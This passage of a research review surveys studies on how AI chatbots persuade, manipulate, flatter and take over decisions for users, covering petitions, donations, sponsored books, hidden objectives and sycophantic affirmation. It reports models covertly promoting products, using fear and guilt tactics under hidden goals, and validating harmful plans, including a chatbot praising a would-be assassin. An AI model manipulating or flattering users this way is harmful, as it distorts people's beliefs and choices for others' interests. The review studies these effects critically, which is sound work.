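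Teng and colleagues checked whether high and low ratings would have drifted toward the middle without persuasion by splitting the harmless-chat ratings into those that began above 5 and those that began below. Neither set changed significantly in the few minutes between the first two ratings, while the ratings that the chatbot argued about moved in both directions. This is good evidence of an immediate effect but weaker evidence of a lasting one, because after two weeks the high ratings in the harmless-chat group had fallen too. The researchers point out that the persuaded ratings held steady over that period, but if the comparison group was falling, the gap between them was closing. They tested the change from the first rating to the second and from the second to the third. To show that the effect lasted, they would need to test the whole change from first to third against unpersuaded ratings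 that started equally high or low.

The baseline is also a problem, because people in the harmless chats never discussed the scenario. Thinking a case through with anybody for five minutes may make people less extreme about it, which would produce the same pattern as the chatbot's arguments. Having the chatbot argue in a random direction, regardless of the first rating, would deal with both problems.

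Even a lasting effect on these ratings might not reflect a change in values. The chatbot's instructions for leniency included raising the motives of the person being judged, the pressure they were under and whether the harm could be undone. Someone who imagines that the father is worried about his son's debts sees him differently, but may think just as badly of controlling parents as before. A change in values should also show up in how people judge scenarios the chatbot never mentioned.

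### Signing petitions and giving money

People can change an opinion or judgement with little effort, so several teams have measured what they do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) recruited 14,779 British adults and tested whether AI models could persuade people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear weapons, animal welfare and child poverty. To sign, people had to go to another website and enter their name and email address. In two experiments, conversations averaging seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points, compared with people who had chatted to an AI about a neutral topic. In the first experiment, people also gave about 8p more of their bonus to the organisation behind the petition.

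The models and instructions that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. Presenting facts about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes but the worst of eight strategies for getting people to sign. Attitudes changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. So the models got many people to act on something they already wanted, which is not a goal shift. An assistant might likewise get the teacher to send a letter she had been putting off for a year.

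The contest between AI and expert persuaders also included a donation experiment. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with Claude Opus 4.6, which was instructed to win donations, or with a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a non-political chat, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence. When the researchers gave participants another chance to donate about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

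Most people who ask an AI for advice are not talking to one that has been told to persuade them. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested that case in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*. Of their 572 participants, about 420 decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and the Against Malaria Foundation, and the others served as human advisers. The AI adviser was ChatGPT-5.5, whose instructions described the decision but did not ask it to push people either way.

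| Advice | Average donation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI adviser | £25.80 | £21.90 to £29.70 |
| Human adviser | £28.30 | £24.50 to £32.20 |
| None | £30.40 | £26.20 to £34.50 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, but people rated the AI advisers as much more trustworthy and convincing than the human ones. How convincing people find an adviser is therefore a poor predictor of whether the advice changes anything. One likely reason for the lack of significant differences is that the two kinds of adviser recommended almost the same amounts, averaging £36.70 and £35.90 when they named a figure. When the researchers asked the model to decide for itself, however, it gave away the whole £97.

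This result doesn't rule out an effect of AI advice on giving, because the data are compatible with AI advice cutting donations by about £10 or raising them by about £1, compared with no advice. The evidence for "no difference" is weak in that comparison and somewhat stronger when AI advice is compared with human advice. We also can't be certain why a model raised donations in one experiment and not in the other. The instruction to persuade is the obvious candidate, but a sure £1 is also easier to give away than a share of £97 that one might win.

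### Models that serve somebody else

If the instruction to persuade matters so much, it matters who gives it, and that could be a company with something to sell. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book to receive. They designated a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored, without telling most participants. Because these books were picked at random, they were on average no better or worse than the rest.

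| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in naming the promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them covertly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

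The labels made no significant difference to what people chose. The researchers also offered everyone $1 instead of the book. About a third kept the book, and people who had used a persuasive chatbot did so about as often as those who had used the search engine. After the researchers revealed the sponsorship, the share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in the persuasion groups, but most people who had kept it stayed with their choice.

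As in the imagined experiment with two assistants that lean different ways, people's contentment is no evidence that the choice was their own, because a random draw decided which books the chatbot pushed. But the stakes were low, since the readers wanted something to read and the chatbot changed only which book they chose.

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal in conversations with people in Britain, the United States and India about public policy, investments or food supplements. In some conversations, they also told it to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. The comparison group read cards that were just as one-sided, so the experiments measure what conversation adds to slanted information. The experiments had 10,101 participants in total.

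The results varied by subject. On policy, the model changed opinions and willingness to sign a petition more than the cards did, but not donations. On investments, it changed how people wanted to divide their money and made them more willing to stake a real bonus on the plan. On supplements, it had no significant effect on what people did, and without the manipulative tactics it was worse than the cards at strengthening a preference people already had. The model used the tactics in 30% of its policy replies when told to and in 9% when not told to, but it was no more effective on policy with them. Results from India also differed from those in the other countries on nearly every measure, so an effect on one subject in one country is weak evidence of how a model would influence people on another subject elsewhere.

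The conversations closest to the teacher's are in *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), in which 1,035 people asked GPT-4o for everyday advice, including whether to put more time into a career or into quality of life. In the harmful version of that question, the model had a hidden incentive to favour productivity over well-being. The researchers measured agreement with the statement "Overworking can improve life outcomes", which is a belief about the effects of work rather than a value. Across all the conditions, ratings moved by about 16 points out of 100 in one direction or the other, though the median change was close to zero. Automated tools for detecting manipulative language barely predicted whose ratings would change. The researchers didn't contact participants again, so it is not known whether the changes lasted.

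People can resist a hidden interest if they learn enough about it. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, built a chat interface that marks manipulative messages, names the tactic and explains whose interest it may serve. Among 488 people taking advice from a model with a harmful hidden objective, those with the interface shifted their beliefs 78% less than those without it. Warnings had failed against biased autocomplete, and labels had barely helped the book buyers. These disclosures may have succeeded because they were more specific and appeared beside the manipulative text. However, the researchers had set the hidden objective themselves, and anyone who offers such a tool to the public will first have to find out what the objective is.

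### From an opinion to an objective

None of these experiments followed what people were trying to achieve over weeks or months. Suppose a model persuades a man that his city needs a new tram line. If he says so in a survey, his attitude has changed, and if he signs a petition that afternoon, he has acted on it. If he has wanted better public transport for years, the model has only prompted him to do something about it. But if he had never thought about trams, and three months later he spends his Saturdays on the campaign and has dropped his Italian class to make room for it, he has a new goal.

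The Italian class matters because goals compete for the same evenings and money, whereas a person can agree with any number of statements without giving anything up. Before any conversation, and without mentioning the issue, researchers could ask people to list their current projects and how they divide their free time among them. They would ask again some months later and check the answers against what people had joined, paid for or given up.

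They would also need to know what kind of change produced the new objective. If the man learns that the model's passenger figures were wrong and drops the campaign, his objective depended on believing them. If he carries on, he may have come to care more about shared services, or he may only be reluctant to abandon something he has worked on. A change in his values should also affect other choices, such as how he votes on the local library.

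To attribute the new objective to the AI, researchers would have to randomly assign people to talk with the model, a human campaigner, or neither. This would be expensive but possible. If one person in a hundred takes up such a cause anyway, and a conversation with the model doubles that rate, a study with about 2,300 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The three groups would total about 6,900 people, and the political persuasion experiments of 2025 had eleven times as many.

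## Sycophancy strengthens the goal the person already had

The models in the persuasion experiments argued for assigned positions. An ordinary assistant has no assigned position and often follows the user's lead. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user more than the facts warrant. If sycophancy changes what people want, it should do so mostly by making them surer of something they were already inclined to do.

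### Claims, actions and outlook

The simplest kind of sycophancy is agreeing with a false claim. If the teacher writes that most tutors in her town earn more than her headteacher and the assistant agrees, anyone with the figures can see the mistake.

Validation of a person's actions is harder to check. If a user says she shouted at a colleague who questioned her plan, the assistant might call her reaction understandable. The Star's *Seeking a sounding board* (2026) points out that there is no objective truth about right and wrong social behaviour, so researchers have no correct answer to compare the response with. A model can even flatter a user by contradicting them. In an example from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), somebody writes that they think they did something wrong, and the model answers that they did what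 was right for them.

A model can also affirm people without praising them. In an earlier version of the same paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) note that when a user says what they think and asks what to do, a model that offers suggestions without questioning the premise implicitly accepts it. The assistant would do this if it answered the teacher's first message with a list of steps for leaving.

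*Mirroring* means adapting output to the user's own views and aims. Suppose the assistant has gathered over several weeks that the teacher blames managers for most of what is wrong with schools. When she asks it to explain a new education policy, it describes the policy as another burden invented by managers, adopting her outlook without endorsing anything she said. Some mirroring is good service, such as giving vegetarian recipes to a vegetarian. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) count mirroring as sycophancy when it becomes excessive, and acknowledge that where to draw that line is a normative question.

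### Why ratings reward agreement

People tend to like answers that agree with them, and training on ratings can turn a slight preference into a strong habit. Suppose that a pretrained network would agree with a mistaken user half the time, and that raters choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time. By the formula for preference models, a 55% preference corresponds to a lead of 0.2 points. Training then raises the odds of agreeing as follows:

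new odds = old odds × e^(lead / *β*)

Here *β* is the strength of the penalty for straying from the pretrained network. If *β* is 0.1, the odds of agreeing rise from 1:1 to 7.4:1, so the assistant agrees 88% of the time. If *β* is 0.05, it agrees 98% of the time. These invented numbers show why an assistant can be much more sycophantic than its raters wanted. Fortune (2026) cites a 2024 Anthropic paper which concluded that sycophancy is common among AI assistants and that human preference judgements are probably part of the cause.

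The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 is the best-documented case. The update included a training signal from users' ratings, changes to memory and fresher data. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), each change had looked beneficial on its own. After the release on 24 and 25 April, the model complimented users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

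Before the release, the update generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and it gave more weight to the users' response. Users' approval had therefore helped both to train the update and to clear it for release. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve.

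### The person sets the direction

Suppose two teachers rate their wish to leave the profession from 0 to 10, and one starts at 4 and the other at 6. An assistant that tends to favour leaving might move them to 5 and 7, which raises the average by one point and keeps the gap the same. A sycophantic assistant would encourage the first teacher to stay and the second to leave, moving them to 3 and 7. The average would still be 5, but the gap would double from 2 points to 4.

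Sycophancy alone therefore can't explain how a person and an assistant would come to pursue the goals the model tends toward. If sycophancy were the only influence, people would become more committed to the goals they already had, and those who started with opposite goals would end up further apart.

However, the person may not have had a settled goal to begin with. The teacher was exhausted when she first wrote to the assistant, and in a different week she might have asked about part-time work. If the assistant treats whatever she says first as her settled wish, it can lead her to make plans based on a mood.

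Becoming surer of one's own goal may also mean losing some control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them, including the ability to set new goals when the old ones stop making sense. By this definition, a teacher who won't give up on tutoring, whatever bad news she gets, has lost some control, even though tutoring was her own idea.

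### Feeling in the right

Cheng and colleagues first measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, endorse what a user has done or plans to do.

| What the models responded to | Number | Endorsed by humans | Endorsed by models |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice | 3,027 | 39% | About 87% |
| Reddit posts in which readers had blamed the person posting | 2,000 | 0% | 51% |
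| Statements describing harmful or dishonest actions | 6,560 | Not compared | 47% |

The widely reported finding that AI affirms users "49% more often" than humans appears to be the average of 48, 51 and 47. If so, the figure is a difference in percentage points and covers all three sets, not only quarrels. The rates also exclude replies that neither clearly endorsed nor clearly rejected the action, which left 885 of the 3,027 requests for advice for a typical model.

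Reddit is a questionable baseline for human judgement. The posts came from a forum called "Am I the Asshole", whose readers judge strangers and don't have to stay friends with them. The human answers to general requests came from top-voted Reddit replies and professional advice columnists, who may also be blunter than a friend would be. In the second set, the human rate is zero because the researchers selected posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. If they had asked one random reader about each post, some would have sided with the poster.

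Cheng and colleagues accept that Reddit may reflect the norms of a particular population, but report that their results held when they used online crowdworkers' judgements instead. The third set depends less on comparison with other people's judgements. In one case, somebody proposes copying a former supervisor's signature onto their work, which most people would recognise as wrong.

The researchers then tested the effect on 2,405 Americans in three experiments. In the first two, people imagined themselves in a conflict and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot for eight turns. The endorsing chatbot took people's side about as often as leading commercial models do. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example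 by apologising.

| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own past conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The figures compare people who got endorsement with people who got criticism. Neither the warmth of the reply nor the label made a significant difference to them. In letters to the other person, 75% of those who got criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who got endorsement. The endorsing replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may partly explain the difference. People still rated the endorsing replies as better, trusted the model more and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

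These are judgements about one's own conduct and statements of intention. Wanting to mend a friendship could be a goal, but the researchers didn't follow people to see what became of it. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues did run one of the five studies in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* for three weeks, and they report that sycophantic AI changed how people approached their closest relationships.

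### Choices that moved closer together

Conlon and Schwardmann reached a much more reassuring conclusion in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026). They gave 1,500 Americans ten decisions each from a set of thirty, such as dividing money between a savings account and a stock fund, estimating a tax bill, or sending part of $3 to a stranger. Many of the decisions affected what participants earned. For each decision, participants first said which way they were leaning. They then either decided straight away, talked to a chatbot for a few minutes before deciding, or did the same with a version that had an added instruction to help them feel confident in their leaning and their reasons. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2.

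Even the ordinary version was sycophantic. It agreed with people more than it disagreed in all thirty tasks, and 62% of the considerations it raised supported their leaning. The researchers then measured the gap between the average choices of people leaning in opposite directions, in standard deviations:

| | Change among those leaning up | Change among those leaning down | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
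| No chat | – | – | 1.03 |
| Ordinary chatbot | −0.11 | +0.10 | 0.81 |
| More sycophantic chatbot | −0.01 | +0.02 | 1.00 |

The ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. The estimated gap narrowed in 25 of the thirty tasks, and only one task, on how much people would pay for coffee, showed signs of the opposite effect. With the more sycophantic chatbot, the gap was statistically indistinguishable from the gap with no chat. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 experts, 82% of whom had predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push people further apart.

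The most likely explanation is that the chatbot told people things they had not considered. Someone leaning towards the stock fund has already thought of reasons to choose it, so one mention of the risk may add more than four supporting arguments. In tasks with a correct answer, people also made smaller errors after talking to the ordinary chatbot. The researchers tested two other explanations, extra time to think and a backlash against obvious flattery, and found no support for either.

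The study's findings are less reassuring about the other half of entrenchment, goals becoming more fixed. People who talked to the ordinary chatbot were more certain that their final choice was best for them. People who talked to the more sycophantic version were even more certain, although it improved their accuracy less. So flattery may make people's choices harder to revise even if it doesn't change them.

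### Why the two studies disagree

Much of the conflict comes from the baseline. Cheng and colleagues compared an approving AI with a disapproving one, with no group that went without AI. In the live-chat experiment, people rated themselves at about 5.2 after approval and 4.2 after criticism. If they would have rated themselves at 4.2 without any chat, flattery caused the whole difference. If they would have rated themselves at 5.2, flattery had no effect and criticism made them humbler. The researchers tried neutral replies, but people often took them as approval.

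Conlon and Schwardmann did have a no-chat group, and in their data more sycophancy widened the gap from 0.81 to 1.00. They therefore agree with Cheng and colleagues about the direction of flattery's effect. The two teams disagree about whether assistants as sycophantic as today's leave people more entrenched than they would have been alone.

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) examined attitudes to four political topics among 3,285 people. Agreeable chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and disagreeable ones had the opposite effect. This suggests that the difference Cheng and colleagues measured came partly from agreement and partly from disagreement. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, standard models without special instructions had no effect on attitudes in Rathje and Ye's study.

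The outcomes also differ, because people can tell a researcher they are unwilling to apologise without giving anything up, but they lose money when they send it to a stranger. The persuasion experiments found that changes in attitude often don't match changes in action, so there is no reason to expect these two measures to agree. But a small payment to a stranger isn't obviously a better guide than a stated intention to what somebody will do about a quarrel with a sister.

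I think the most important difference is what people were deciding about. A chatbot can provide information about taxes and stock funds that most people don't have. Its only information about a quarrel is what the user has told it. The most useful thing it could add is how the other person might see the quarrel, which the flattering replies tended to leave out. People also have more to lose by finding that they were wrong about a friend than by changing their minds about a tax bill. Conlon and Schwardmann found no difference between moral and non-moral tasks, but none of their moral tasks asked people to judge something they had already done. They accept that sycophancy may do more harm where people's identity or ego is at stake.

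People may like being agreed with only up to a point, which would explain why studies seem to disagree about whether users prefer flattery. Cheng and colleagues and Rathje and colleagues both found that users preferred a chatbot that agreed with them to one that opposed them. Conlon and Schwardmann compared an already agreeable chatbot with a gushing one, and people found the gushing one slightly less useful and less enjoyable. Real use gives some support to the worry that users reward flattery, since Sharma and colleagues found that users rated potentially disempowering conversations more highly. But the 54 other models that Conlon and Schwardmann tested had not become significantly more sycophantic since 2024, so companies don't seem to be competing to flatter users.

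Rathje and colleagues found that one-sided facts made attitudes more extreme, while validation made the conversation more enjoyable. Similarly, Conlon and Schwardmann found that the share of supporting arguments predicted people's choices better than flattery did. If a developer removed the compliments but kept the one-sided selection of facts, the assistant would therefore be more businesslike but entrench people about as much.

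### Assistants that remember the user

Many assistants now keep a profile of each user, which gives them more to agree with. Jain and colleagues had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks in place of their usual ones, and collected about 90 requests from each. They then gave five models ten descriptions of conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts in which readers had blamed the poster. They counted how often the models' replies did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong, first without any background and then with either the student's past conversations or a short profile drawn from them.

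| Model | No background | Change with past conversations | Change with a profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

Each profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and that instruction may matter more than the profile's contents. Llama and Gemini also became more agreeable after long stretches of unrelated text that contained nothing about the user. GPT-5.1 barely changed, so memory doesn't necessarily make a model more sycophantic.

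Two of the models explained political topics to the students, who rated how closely each explanation matched their own views. This mirroring, by contrast, increased only when the model had correctly worked out the student's views, and then by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. Both results describe what the models wrote. The researchers didn't measure whether reading such responses for two weeks changed any student's mind.

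### How agreement can run away

A small number of people have become certain of very strange things after long conversations with chatbots. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner et al., 2026) describes Eugene Torres, an accountant who began by using a chatbot for office tasks and within weeks believed that he was trapped in a false universe. He cut ties with his family on the chatbot's advice. A chatbot can also affirm a dangerous plan someone already has. In December 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail, a 19-year-old British man who planned to kill Queen Elizabeth II, told his companion chatbot that he was an assassin, and it replied that it was impressed. Police arrested him on Christmas Day in the grounds of Windsor Castle, carrying a loaded crossbow.

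Chandra and colleagues simulated a perfectly rational person to test whether someone who is neither ill nor gullible could be drawn into a false belief in the same way. She starts at even odds on a claim, such as that vaccines are safe. In each round, she voices an opinion, chosen at random with probability equal to her current confidence in it. The chatbot has two new pieces of evidence and reports one. Each piece points towards the truth with probability 0.6 and away from it with probability 0.4, so she multiplies her odds by 1.5 in favour of whichever answer the reported piece supports.

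To become 99% sure of the falsehood, she must hear 12 more pieces of evidence for it than against it, because 1.5¹² is the first power of 1.5 above 99. An impartial chatbot that reports pieces at random has less than a 1% chance of making her that sure, however long they talk.

A fully sycophantic chatbot reports, or makes up, whatever best supports the opinion a user has just voiced. If a user voices a false opinion first, they hear evidence for it, become more likely to voice it again, and then hear more evidence for it. Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds each with such a chatbot, and half ended with the user nearly certain of the falsehood. The chatbot wasn't trying to convince users of anything, and other simulated users became equally sure of the truth. Even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, users became nearly certain of the falsehood more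 often than with an impartial chatbot.

Making the chatbot truthful reduces the problem but doesn't end it, because true evidence can still mislead her. When she voices the false opinion, a truthful sycophant can support it whenever at least one of its two pieces of evidence points that way, which happens 64% of the time (1 − 0.6 × 0.6).

Warning her also helps, but doesn't fully protect her. In another version, she knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and estimates how much from its replies. If it nearly always agrees with her, she notices and discounts it. If it does so up to half the time, spirals remain more common than with an impartial chatbot. Truthful flattery works better on a forewarned user than invented evidence, probably because it is harder to detect. This partly supports the finding that warnings didn't protect people from biased autocomplete, though the researchers introduced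 that bias, whereas this one comes from the user's own opinion.

The simulation concerns a belief with a true answer rather than a goal, and its rational user has no other sources of information, such as friends, newspapers or a doctor. Once she is nearly always voicing the false opinion, each reply from the truthful sycophant moves her towards it by 0.28 of a piece of evidence on average (0.64 − 0.36). One headline picked at random would move her 0.2 of a piece back towards the truth, so one headline per reply would slow her drift towards the false opinion and two would reverse it. Someone who has cut ties with his family, as Torres did, has fewer sources of such evidence.

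## Handing over decisions that depend on one's values

People often ask an AI system "what should I do?" without offering an opinion, or ask for a plan without saying what it should achieve. The system can't answer without supplying part of the goal. This is *delegation*, leaving a choice that depends on one's values to the AI system. It can give people new objectives even when nobody is trying to persuade them. It differs from sycophancy, in which the assistant agrees with an opinion the person already has.

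### From a vague request to an objective

Suppose a man called Daniel types "Help me sort out my finances this year". He says he has no savings and has £500 a month left after rent, food and bills. He sends £150 of this to his mother, spends £120 going to football with his brother, and can't say where the other £230 goes.

The assistant has to decide what "sort out" means. Daniel might want to stop worrying, or to know where the £230 goes, but the assistant takes the obvious reading, that he wants to save. It sets a target of three months' expenses, a common rule of thumb, which for him is £4,500. Because he said "this year", it divides that by twelve and sets aside £375 a month. That leaves £125 for his mother and the football, which cost £270 together, so the assistant allots £75 to his mother and £50 to the football.

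| What Daniel left open | What the plan assumes | What this decides about his values |
|---|---|---|
| What "sorted out" means | More savings | How much security matters compared with other things |
| The size of the reserve | Three months' expenses | How much risk he should live with |
| The deadline | Twelve months | How much to give up now for safety later |
| What to cut | His mother's money and the football | What he owes his family |

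The deadline is the main reason he would have to cut what he spends on his mother and the football. Over two years he would need to save only £187.50 a month, and he could keep paying for both in full. Perhaps "this year" only meant that he wanted to get started.

Daniel can object, but first he has to notice an assumption and care enough to send another message. He will probably notice the cut to his mother's money. He is less likely to question the three-month reserve, because it looks like a fact about personal finance. If he restores his mother's £150 and accepts everything else, the £4,500 reserve stays in the plan. By March the assistant is reporting his progress towards it, and if a friend asks what he is working towards, he will name the reserve, so his vague instruction has become an objective. Whether this counts as a goal shift depends on the baseline, since a leaflet on saving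 might have recommended the same reserve.

Real financial advice from AI also contains things that people didn't ask about. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes research in which only 6% of users brought up liquidity (how easily they could get at their money), but 83% of the AI's responses mentioned it. One in five users asked about saving, yet the advice consistently favoured safe options such as high-yield savings accounts and government bonds. These figures don't measure what users wanted afterwards.

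When giving mental health advice, people and AI chatbots are both far more likely to suggest doing more than cutting back, according to the University of Bath's *Why mental health advice often adds to your to-do list* (2025). Someone who asks how to feel less overwhelmed may be advised to keep a journal and attend a yoga class. Because people give the same kind of advice, comparing AI with human advisers might show no effect of AI here.

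### Delegation in 1.5 million conversations

Sharma and colleagues looked for this behaviour in 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first filtered out conversations where the behaviour was unlikely, such as purely technical ones, and those where the user showed malicious intent. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest as "none", "mild", "moderate" or "severe" for their potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements and actions. The researchers also had a model write short descriptions of the conversations and group similar ones, so they could study patterns without reading anyone's messages.

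For value judgements and actions, the ratings mostly reflect how much the user hands over. Occasionally asking for the AI's opinion on a question of values, but keeping the final say, is rated mild, while trusting only the AI's ethical guidance is rated severe. For actions, asking "should I send this now?" is mild, and leaving many decisions to the AI across different areas of life is severe.

Anthropic gives these approximate rates:

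| Potential to distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases are rare, but Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs.

The researchers checked the system's ratings against human ones, and over 95% were within one level. This is a loose standard, because a system that answered "mild" every time would be within one level of everything except "severe". Severe cases are also rare, so even a low error rate could distort their count. If the system wrongly rated one conversation in 2,000 as severe for beliefs, those mistakes would make up about two thirds of the conversations it rated severe in that category. The filter also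 screened out about a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe potential. Sharma and colleagues present their results as a broad picture rather than precise estimates.

The differences between topics are large enough to hold even if the estimates contain a good deal of error. Between 8% and 10% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with under 1% for software development. The rate was also under 1% for education and career, which would include the teacher's questions about leaving her job, but that category probably contains a lot of homework.

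When users handed over actions, the AI most often wrote complete scripts. In one group of conversations, users consulted Claude about romantic messages over 50 to 100 exchanges or more. Claude supplied the exact wording, emojis and timing, such as waiting three or four hours before replying. Users seemed to send the messages with little or no change and came straight back for the next one. When users handed over value judgements, they asked Claude whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner was manipulating them, and it gave a verdict. Anthropic stresses that users actively sought these answers and that Claude obliged instead of redirecting them. Users who seemed vulnerable, for example because of a crisis or isolation, were more likely to have such conversations.

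Some users later regretted what they had done. In 0.018% of conversations, or about 270, users showed signs of having acted against their own values, often by sending a message Claude had drafted. One typical comment was "It wasn't me." Signs that a user had adopted a false belief were more common, at 0.048%, and most of these users still held the belief.

The researchers found no case in this sample of a user adopting a value judgement that was not their own, the category closest to a change in goals. But they could detect such a case only if the user recognised it and said so in the same conversation. A person whose values had really changed would have little reason to complain, so this method would miss the changes most relevant to this section.

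People also seemed to like these conversations at the time. In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs-up more often than average. Approval fell below average when there were signs that the user had acted against their own values, but not when the user had taken on a false belief. Moderate and severe cases became more common in this set between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether the models changed, the users changed, or different kinds of users began leaving ratings.

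Training assistants on approval might make them more likely to make decisions for people. Sharma and colleagues tested this on a preference model. They had Claude write 3,600 conversations in which a user might hand over their judgement, and kept the 360 most likely to draw a response that accepted it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 responses to each. Picking the responses that the preference model scored highest hardly changed the share that took over the user's judgement, so training with this preference model would probably neither create nor remove the behaviour. The researchers warn that their automated grader was noisy and sometimes rated nearly identical responses differently.

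All these figures come from one company's product. They mostly measure the potential for harm in single conversations, so they can't show how many people's goals changed.

### Whether people follow the advice

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,302 British adults, most of whom spent 20 minutes discussing a health, career or relationship problem with GPT-4o. A comparison group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed its advice. The model had also made suggestions to the hobby group, and 59.5% of them said they had followed those.

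People weren't noticeably more careful when more was at stake. Over 60% followed advice that the researchers' automated system rated as high-stakes. People who had talked about careers followed the advice less often than those who had talked about health (65% against 73%). Giving the model personal information about the participant raised the share who followed the advice from 73.6% to 77.7%.

These are people's own reports of what they did, and some may have wanted to please the researchers. The study also does not show how many would have done the same thing without any advice. For example, a woman who already planned to see her doctor would count as having followed the AI's advice if it told her to go. But people were also more likely to follow advice that surprised them, which is less likely to match what they already planned. This was only a correlation, and the study did not record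 anyone's goals.

People who discussed a problem felt slightly worse immediately afterwards than those who talked about hobbies, but two to three weeks later there was no difference in well-being. Luettgau and colleagues conclude that personal advice had no lasting benefit over casual conversation. However, one 20-minute chat might not be enough to change well-being, and someone might handle a family quarrel better without scoring higher on a mood questionnaire. The researchers also filtered out harmful replies before participants saw them, so the study does not test what happens when people follow dangerous advice.

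### Goals in the assistant's memory

Daniel's assistant could at least read his request afresh each time, but an assistant with a memory may not. People can write some of that memory themselves, for example in ChatGPT's custom instructions, but an assistant can also summarize past conversations on its own, even if the user never asked it to record their goals.

In her first week, the teacher wrote that she was exhausted and thinking of tutoring full time. Suppose the assistant stored this as "User is leaving teaching to start a tutoring business", which leaves out her exhaustion and turns a thought into a decision. In the sixth week she asks how to manage a difficult class, and the assistant assumes she only has to cope until summer. When she asks for a household budget, the one it drafts includes no salary after August. The assistant is now using the stored objective as a default in conversations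 that aren't about the business. The assistant in Tomašev and colleagues' model held her back with an estimate that had once been accurate, whereas this note was wrong from the start.

Memory could also protect her. Sharma and colleagues suggest that assistants that retain knowledge of a user's values may be less likely to distort those values. If the notes recorded that she cares about pupils whose parents can't pay, the assistant could ask what the business plan does for them. How well this works depends largely on whether the notes record lasting values or passing moods, and whether she can read and correct them.

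Experiments on chatbot memory have so far measured how people feel about advice, not what they want. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version of the chatbot had no memory, another received a summary of the earlier conversations that a model rewrote after each day, and a third received a profile based on a questionnaire.

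As the days passed, people felt closer to all three versions and rated them as more competent. Memory made no significant difference to either, but the number of personal details people shared grew faster with the version that had memory. At the end of the first day, people were less inclined to take advice from either personalised version than from the one without personal information. The memory version had nothing to remember yet, so the researchers suggest that its instructions to personalise may explain this.

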